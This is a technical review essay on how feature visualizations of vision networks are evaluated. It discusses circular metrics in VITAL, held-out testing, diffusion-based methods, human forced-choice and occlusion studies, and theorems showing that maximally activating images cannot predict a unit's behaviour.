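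$$\frac{(5-4)^2 + (1-0)^2 + (8-8)^2 + (2-2)^2}{4} = 0.5$$

An image that repeats one motif everywhere might have activations (8, 8, 8, 8). Its maximum equals the highest target, but its loss is 29 because the reference images have high values in only a few places. The method therefore discourages repetition. The total loss is the sum of these differences over the layers, plus small penalties on pixel values like those in DeepInversion.

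This loss makes several scores circular on ResNet-50. The network's second-to-last features are the averages of the channels in its last block, and VITAL matches that block. Sorting a list doesn't change its average, so if the match were perfect, the features $\phi$ of the optimized image would be the average of those of the $N$ reference images:

$$\phi(x^*) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi(x_n)$$

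The logits are weighted sums of these features plus a constant, so they would also equal the photographs' average logits. A good match therefore nearly guarantees the right label, even though VITAL never explicitly maximizes the class logit. The published probabilities are close to this prediction. For the tiger class, ResNet-50 assigns 86.3% to "tiger" and 13.6% to "tiger cat" on the ImageNet photographs, and 86.1% and 13.8% on VITAL's image. DeepInversion, which maximizes the class probability, reaches 99.8%.

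A perfect match would also put the image at the centre of its reference photographs in this layer. The loss would therefore largely explain the t-SNE plot of dog breeds, as well as a low FID and a low plausibility score in that layer.

The loss has less control over how the image is arranged. Sorting discards position and treats each channel separately, so the loss in any one layer would stay the same if a lemon's yellow and its pitted texture ended up in different places. Comparisons that track position, or which channels are active together, therefore test something the loss doesn't directly control. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, such as that of an ambulance, and that matching distributions loses local detail and gave a Persian cat an unrealistic structure.

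### Whether the reference images supply the content

Defenders of VITAL can reply that matching natural activations is the method's purpose. If the problem with older visualizations is that networks process them differently from photographs, a method that corrects this has solved the problem, and a low FID confirms it. On this view, optimizing what the metric measures is not a flaw. Görgün and colleagues also added the CLIP test because their other scores relied on the visualized network.

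I accept this defence for the claim that the activations are natural, but an explanation also has to depend on the unit. A method that ignored the network and returned a random lemon photograph would score well on every naturalness metric in the benchmark. VITAL is not that simple, but for class units it chooses the references by their label, and its loss doesn't use the weights that connect the last block to the logit. If someone swapped the "lemon" and "bus" weights, the image for the "lemon" unit would still show a lemon. Own-model accuracy would expose the swap, so it has some diagnostic value even though an unmodified network almost guarantees a high score.

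The corruption test, in which Görgün and colleagues mixed photographs from other classes into the references, gives direct evidence that the references shape the image. The network and the unit stayed the same, but CLIP recognition fell steadily:

| Photographs added from other classes | Own-model accuracy (%) | Recognized by CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90 | 66.62 |
| 5 | 99.97 | 61.03 |
| 10 | 99.83 | 56.20 |
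| 20 | 99.93 | 47.30 |

Averaging explains why own-model accuracy barely moved. If 50 lemon photographs have an average "lemon" logit of 20 and 20 other photographs have an average of 0, the average over all 70 is still 14.3. If one of those 20 is a bus photograph with a "bus" logit of 20, it adds only about 0.3 to the average "bus" logit.

Görgün and colleagues partly address this by multiplying each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit, before matching. They use this weighting for intermediate neurons, where grass might otherwise appear in the image for a unit that responds to a bird's beak. The weighting also makes plain feature distances a less circular metric, because the loss no longer matches raw activations.

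They also tried the weighting on class units. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted image concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spore print, which they take to be what the network uses. People also look at the stem, so the researchers describe a trade-off between images that people understand and images that are faithful to what the network uses. Their main method for class units omits the weighting, so its images can include parts of the object that aren't needed to activate the unit.

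A useful control would be to run VITAL with the same lemon photographs on a network with random weights. If CLIP recognized the resulting images nearly as often, the photographs would explain most of the recognition.

### Scores that move in opposite directions

Images can do well on the score they were optimized for and still do poorly on others. Plug-In Inversion minimizes a classification loss, and ConvNeXt-base gave the intended label to every image the method generated for it. But CLIP recognized only 1.97% of those images, and their FID with ResNet-50 features was 405.50, worse than MACO's 369.64.

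Part of the high FID comes from a deliberate choice to rescale and shift the image's colours at random throughout the search. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that this forces the search to find meaningful content, because realistic colours alone no longer raise the class score. They add that images made with a prior may score well just for having natural colours and textures. But unnatural colours can't easily explain the low CLIP score, since CLIP recognized 38.47% of the method's images for ViT-L-32. The published code also didn't give a batch size for ConvNeXt-base, so Görgün and colleagues had to choose one, and a poor choice may have hurt the result.

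Ghiasi and colleagues also got mixed results in their own test on other classifiers. For images made from a ViT-B/32, the classifiers recognized 77.0% of theirs and 35.2% of DeepDream's. For ResMLP, a network without convolutions or attention, DeepDream was slightly ahead, 51.3% to 49.2%.

In an ablation of MACO on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed the crops and noise from the version without a mask. The logit, which MACO maximizes, rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but FID worsened from 208.1 to 324.5. Maximizing the logit therefore doesn't by itself produce a good FID, so MACO's FID is less circular than DeepInversion's or VITAL's.

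The rise in the logit may exaggerate the conflict, because the search with crops maximizes the average logit over enlarged pieces of the image, and the whole image can have a low logit even if the search went well. The ablation also does not show which version explains the unit best, and a researcher who chose between them by FID would be optimizing FID by hand. The images with a logit of 11.7 are closer to the strongest stimulus, and those with an FID of 208.1 are closer to ordinary input.

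### Held-out evaluation

The usual remedy in machine learning is to test on something that was not used in training. For optimized images, this means scoring them with layers, feature extractors and photographs that were not used to optimize them.

**Layers.** Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet-50 gave high-quality images. A researcher could make images this way and compare activations in the third block, which the loss doesn't include. It would be a mistake to match one layer exactly and test a later one, because the network computes later activations from earlier ones, so two images that agree at every position in the third block will also agree in the fourth.

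DeepInversion scores high on other ImageNet classifiers but low with CLIP, which suggests that the feature extractor used for testing should differ from the network used for optimization in both training data and task.

An image should be scored against different reference photographs from the ones used to make it. Suppose a lemon image is at a distance of 4 from the nearest photograph used to make it, and 9 from the nearest in an equally large set that the method never used. If real lemon photographs are also typically 9 from their nearest neighbour in the second set, the image passes, and the 4 only reflects the fitting. If they are typically 6 away, the image has copied peculiarities of the photographs used to make it.

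When Görgün and colleagues took VITAL's references from the test set, FID got somewhat worse and CLIP recognition fell from 66.62% to 61.63%. This shows that the method doesn't need photographs the network trained on. The experiment isn't quite a held-out evaluation, because they don't state which photographs they used to compute FID. If their test set was ImageNet's validation set, using 50 references per class would leave no images for computing FID.

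Held-out data also becomes a less independent test as researchers use it to adjust their methods. For example, if they keep making changes until CLIP recognition improves, CLIP becomes part of the optimization, and they need another network for the final test.

### Diffusion-based methods

Newer methods often take their prior from a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into a vector, Stable Diffusion turns the vector into an image, and the gradient of the neuron's activation runs back through both to the prompt. Stable Diffusion's parameters stay fixed.

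This method only produces images that Stable Diffusion can generate from a prompt, so a low FID would be weak evidence about the neuron. CLIP recognition isn't an independent test either, because the method uses part of CLIP to generate the images. An extractor trained without captions, such as DINOv2, would be a better choice, with unoptimized images from the same generator as a baseline.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticizes both kinds of method. It argues that hand-designed constraints, including those of MACO and VITAL, may introduce outside biases, and that going through a prompt loses information, especially for units inside the network. Its alternative, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model without the detour through text. The paper's subtitle refers to a "KL-minimal soft-constraint principle". KL divergence measures how far one probability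 distribution departs from another, and by a standard result, the distribution that departs least from natural images $p(x)$ while reaching a given average activation is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda a(x)}$$

Suppose 1% of natural images have an activation of 5 and the rest have 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the share of activating images rises from 1% to 60%. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula returns natural images, which would have an ideal FID but from which we would learn nothing about the unit. A frame filled with lemon rind, which hardly anyone photographs, has a very low $p(x)$ and would appear only if $\lambda$ or its activation were large. FID therefore partly measures the choice of $\lambda$, so comparisons between such methods should use the same average activation.

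*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to the diffusion model itself. The method starts from an image the model generated with the chosen feature artificially strengthened, then adjusts a compressed version of that image by gradient ascent. Content from the generator is less of a problem here because the generator is the network under study. But the starting image may already show the feature clearly, so its scores need to be reported alongside those of the final image.

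## Whether the scores predict human understanding and model behaviour

People make feature visualizations to understand a network, but none of the scores described so far uses human judgments. A visualization can lie close to photographs in feature space and still mislead viewers about what a unit responds to. The most direct test is to show people some visualizations of a unit and ask them which of two new pictures will activate it more. Someone who has learned nothing from the visualizations should be right about half the time.

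### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on intermediate channels, using Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images for one channel, with strongly activating images on one side of the screen and weakly activating ones on the other. Two photographs appeared between them, one from the channel's highest activations and one from its lowest. Participants picked the photograph they thought activated the channel strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. The reference images were photographs in one condition and images optimized with the Fourier method in another, and a third condition had no reference images.

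In the first experiment, ten participants had an accuracy of 82% (±4 points) with optimized images and 92% (±2 points) with photographs. Without reference images, accuracy was close to chance. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. If we assume participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with optimized images and 84% with photographs.

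A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimized images and 73% for photographs, so under the same assumption participants knew the answer in 30% and 46% of trials. Publications often show one visualization per unit, so their readers' accuracy is probably closer to 65% than to 82%.

Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the gap, since people familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay participants. Accuracy was slightly higher on channels hand-picked for being easy to interpret than on random channels, but the difference was not significant. The experiment had ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

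These accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance. Borowski and colleagues took the two photographs from the extremes to make the task as easy as possible, and two ordinary photographs would be harder to tell apart.

Photographs also have an advantage that has little to do with understanding the channel. Participants can match a new photograph of a bird on a branch to similar reference photographs without knowing whether the channel responds to the bird or the branch. An optimized image that shows only feathers would be harder to match to the new photograph.

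### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to decide which copy activates the unit more. Because both copies show the same scene, recognizing it isn't enough. If one square hides a bird and the other hides a branch, participants have to know which of the two matters to the unit.

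The 2021 study found no evidence that a widely used visualization method gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues summarize this study and the earlier one as showing that strongly activating photographs are more interpretable than feature visualizations. A more cautious reading of the 2021 study is that the visualizations showed no advantage.

*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) later extended the approach to more units and networks, and concluded that making a network larger or training it on more data isn't enough to make its units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues then reused the paper's human data for 84 units.

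Human experiments are slow, and a single network can have thousands of channels. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore aims to replace participants with an automated measure. This would make it much easier to check whether natural-looking images are more helpful, but only if the measure predicts people's answers on units not used to develop it. If it compares images using another network's features, it could also miss the same things as the distances in earlier sections. One reason for caution is a 2019 study by Biessmann and Refiano, cited by Borowski and colleagues, in which quality scores computed without human judgement did not match people's rankings of explanations.

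### MACO's study with 174 participants

Borowski and colleagues tested only Fourier images, so a method with more natural images might help people more. Fel and colleagues tested this for MACO with the covered-photograph task. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, which saw Fourier images, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, or no visualizations. Everyone answered 57 questions, one for each combination of 19 ImageNet classes and three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT). The groups that saw visualizations got a grid of four with each question.

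In the 2021 task, one square is placed where it lowers the unit's activation most, and the other where it keeps the activation as high as possible. The second square often ended up on the background, which made the answer obvious. In a pilot with 42 people, the group without visualizations was right 83% of the time. For the main study, the researchers instead put the second square on an object of another class or on a different part of the same object.

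The analysis compared the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. All four of these differences were statistically significant:

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no visualization | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask, against no visualization | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 |
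| MACO without mask, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 |

If, for example, people were right 60% of the time without visualizations, MACO would raise this to about 75% with the mask and 79% without it.

The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the group without visualizations. Subtracting the rows of the table gives an estimated benefit of 0.26, which would raise the 60% to about 66%. The standard errors for the other comparisons are all 0.13. If this one is the same, the data are consistent with a benefit between zero and about 0.5. The study therefore shows that MACO helps more than the Fourier method, but Fourier images may still help somewhat.

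Participants answered least accurately for the ViT, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly between VGG16 and ResNet50. The visualizations may not be the cause of the ViT result. The squares' positions depend on how they affect a network's activations, so the ViT questions may have been harder even for people who saw no visualizations. Fel and colleagues found that their regression fitted no better when they let each method's benefit vary by network, so they used the simpler model. That model estimates a single benefit for MACO across all three networks, so it can't show whether MACO helps more with the ViT than with the older networks.

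Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people and removed 17 who did significantly worse than chance, which on 57 questions means 21 or fewer correct answers. Only about six of 191 people would score that low by guessing. The other people removed may have misunderstood the question, but a misleading visualization could also push someone below chance, so it matters how many of the 17 came from each group.

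### VITAL's two studies

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to do three tasks. In the first, participants read a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it. In the second, they rated how well images for an intermediate neuron matched photograph patches that strongly activate it. In the third, they described an unlabelled image in a few words, and a text encoder then measured how close the description was to the class name.

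VITAL did best on all three. It received far more ratings of 4 or 5 than the other methods, and its median similarity in the description task was more than 0.2 higher. Its weaker images also scored higher in that task, with a similarity of about 0.5 at the 5th percentile, compared with 0.25 for DeepInversion and MACO.

The description task is the most convincing of the three because participants got no hint of the answer. The design of the second task favours VITAL, because the method matches its images to strongly activating patches of the same kind. None of the tasks requires participants to predict what the network will do. A random photograph of a lemon would probably get top ratings for the "lemon" unit and the description "lemon", whatever the network relies on.

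A second study did involve prediction. Görgün and colleagues recruited 42 people for the covered-photograph task, with four class units and nine intermediate neurons of ResNet-50. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Class units | Intermediate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100 | 95.24 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | not available |
| MACO | 92.86 | 88.89 |
| Fourier | 90.48 | 87.30 |

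The differences between the methods are less clear than they look. The percentages for class units fit one answer per participant for each method, so MACO had three wrong answers out of 42 and the Fourier method had four. The percentages for intermediate neurons fit 126 answers per method, with 6 wrong for VITAL, 14 for MACO and 16 for the Fourier method. VITAL's lead over MACO on these neurons is only borderline significant even if we treat all the answers as independent, which they aren't.

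High accuracy on this task is also hard to interpret without a group that saw no visualizations. If the squares were placed as in the pilot for MACO's study, people might have been right 83% of the time without visualizations. The Fourier method's 87.30% would then be a small improvement.

### From ranking methods to ranking images

Both groups found that their own method scored better on naturalness and helped people more. This is encouraging, but neither study tests whether, among images made by the same method, the more natural ones help more. The regression in MACO's study accounts for the method, network, participant and class, but not for the images' naturalness scores. Fel and colleagues write that their metrics do not necessarily show that the images help people.

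Comparing methods gives very few data points. For class units of ResNet-50, the results of Görgün and colleagues line up like this:

| Method | FID | Recognized by CLIP (%) | Correct answers (%) | Confidence (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 58.79 | 66.62 | 100 | 2.81 |
| DeepInversion | 35.76 | 29.90 | 100 | 2.62 |
| MACO | 360.74 | 12.87 | 92.86 | 2.51 |
| Fourier | 422.44 | 6.73 | 90.48 | 2.45 |

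CLIP recognition ranks the methods in the same order as participants' confidence, while FID swaps the first two. This slightly favours CLIP, but the human results come from only four classes. Both scores also separate VITAL and DeepInversion from the other two methods, but so would any property that only VITAL and DeepInversion share, such as using natural activation statistics.

In some comparisons, the images with better scores did not help people more. In MACO's ablation, the transparency mask improved the plausibility score, but the estimated benefit to participants was higher without it, though not significantly. MACO's images for the ViT had a better FID than those for ResNetV2, yet people did worse on the ViT than on ResNet50. Other classifiers recognized the ViT images less often, so the transferability score, unlike FID, matched the human results. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's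 larger images easier to read despite their worse scores.

A made-up example shows why results for whole methods can't settle the question. Suppose method A's images have distances of 5, 6 and 7 from real photographs, and people are right 80% of the time with each. Method B's images have distances of 11, 12 and 13, and people are right 65% of the time with each. Across all six images, distance and accuracy correlate at −0.96. Within each method, though, distance makes no difference to accuracy, so choosing the most natural of A's images wouldn't improve accuracy. A might be better for some unrelated reason, such as showing one large object instead of many small ones.

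MACO's study could provide a proper test. It used 171 grids of visualizations, 57 for each of the three conditions that showed any. With about 43 people per group, the accuracy for a single grid would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is noisy but usable. A researcher could do the following:

1. Compute the average plausibility score of the four images in each grid.
2. Subtract the accuracy of the group without visualizations on the same question, which removes much of the difference in difficulty between questions.
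3. Correlate the scores with the remaining accuracy separately for each method and network.

The same analysis would work for activation strength, recognition by other models and pathway similarity, but not for FID, which has no value for a single image. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that low pathway similarity may explain why people do better with photographs than with visualizations. However, they measured it for class units, whereas Borowski and colleagues tested people on intermediate channels, so nobody has yet compared pathway similarity with human performance on the same units.

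### What the maximum leaves undetermined

Even a perfectly natural visualization shows only where a unit's activation is highest. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to predict how the unit behaves on other images.

Suppose each image is described by one number, $x$, the share of the frame covered by lemon rind. Two units have activations between 0 and 1:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\ 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\ 2x)$$

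| Share of rind $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum activation of 0 when the frame contains no rind and their maximum of 1 when rind fills it, so they can have the same visualizations. But when rind covers half the frame, as in a close photograph of a lemon, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. If someone who has seen only the visualizations predicts 0.5 for this photograph, they are wrong by 0.5 for both units, and any other prediction is further off for one of them.

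Because these functions have flat parts, several images share the minimum or maximum, so a different search might return different images for the two units. The example also works with $x^{10}$ and $1-(1-x)^{10}$, which each have a single minimum at 0 and a single maximum at 1, but have values of about 0.001 and 0.999 at $x = 0.5$.

Theorem 1 generalizes this. It assumes an ideal visualization, which gives the exact images with the lowest and highest activation and the activation for each. For any unit and any rule that predicts activations from its visualization, another unit exists with the same visualization for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range between minimum and maximum. Always predicting the midpoint is never off by more than half the range, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error. The theorem covers arbitrary functions, neural networks (including those trained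 by minimizing an average loss), piecewise linear functions, and functions that only rise or only fall.

Theorem 2 addresses the easier question of whether the activation for a new image is closer to the minimum or to the maximum. No rule can guarantee the right answer to this either, even for convex functions. If we know a limit on how steeply the unit's activation can change, prediction is possible only when that limit is small.

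Even for a linear unit with two inputs, the images that maximize and minimize it may not show how it responds to other images. Suppose one unit measures how bright the first pixel is, and another measures how dark the second pixel is. An image with a white first pixel and a black second pixel maximizes both units, and the reverse minimizes both. But when both pixels are white, the first unit is at its maximum and the second is at its minimum. Geirhos and colleagues can guarantee exact prediction only for constant functions and straight lines with a single input, but an image has many thousands of inputs.

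Making the visualization more natural doesn't remove the problem. The proofs don't depend on what the maximizing image looks like. Geirhos and colleagues note that the proofs could also be extended to strongly activating photographs, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ elsewhere. Someone can also alter a model to make its visualizations misleading.

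### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection is that these are worst-case results. The theorems prove that every unit has a misleading counterpart, but not that training ever produces one. If nearly all units in real networks resembled $f_2$, people could safely assume that any unit they examined did too.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. They concede that the training data may affect how likely a network is to learn such functions. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which functions training tends to produce, which they leave as an open problem. This seems fair, but it means the theorems rule out a guarantee without showing how often visualizations mislead people in practice.

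Geirhos and colleagues reconcile the theorems with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found by suggesting that a person's way of interpreting visualizations may happen to suit the units in the experiment. The same person would be wrong about other units with the same visualizations, and there is currently no way to know in advance which kind a given unit is.

The forced-choice task is also easier than the one in the theorems. Participants see two photographs from the extremes and only have to choose which activates the unit more. In the lemon example, someone who always picks the photograph with more rind would never choose the less activating one, for either unit, even though they couldn't predict the activation for a half-covered frame. The 82% is therefore evidence that visualizations help people rank very different photographs, but much weaker evidence that they help people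 predict activations in the middle of the range, where most photographs lie.

A better test of such predictions would show participants photographs from the whole range of activations and ask them to estimate each photograph's activation as a percentile. For the lemon units, participants who had seen the same visualizations would then make large errors on at least one unit.

### Straighter optimization paths

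The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the 84 Inception-V1 units that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had studied. The earlier study had measured how well people could tell photographs that strongly activate a unit from photographs that weakly activate it. For each unit, Geirhos and colleagues ran 512 steps of optimization from each of 20 strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. If the unit is close to linear around the photograph, the gradient hardly changes direction and the angle is small.

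Units with smaller angles at the start of the search were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). This relationship is modest, accounting for about 13% of the variation in ranks, and it weakened when later steps were included. The researchers looked at many cut-offs for the number of steps, and the strongest of many correlations tends to be exaggerated, so the result needs repeating on new units with the cut-off fixed in advance.

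Geirhos and colleagues also tried a more global measure, the average distance between the search path and a straight line from the starting photograph to the final image. It had no detectable relationship with people's accuracy (correlation 0.02, p = 0.86), so they call the evidence for their prediction very preliminary.

Unlike the studies of MACO and VITAL, this analysis relates a measure of each unit to human accuracy, but that measure describes how the unit responds near photographs, not how natural the finished visualization is. Researchers could compute activation ratios and plausibility scores for the visualizations of the same 84 units without recruiting new participants. For the plausibility score, they would first have to choose reference photographs for each unit, such as those that activate it most strongly.
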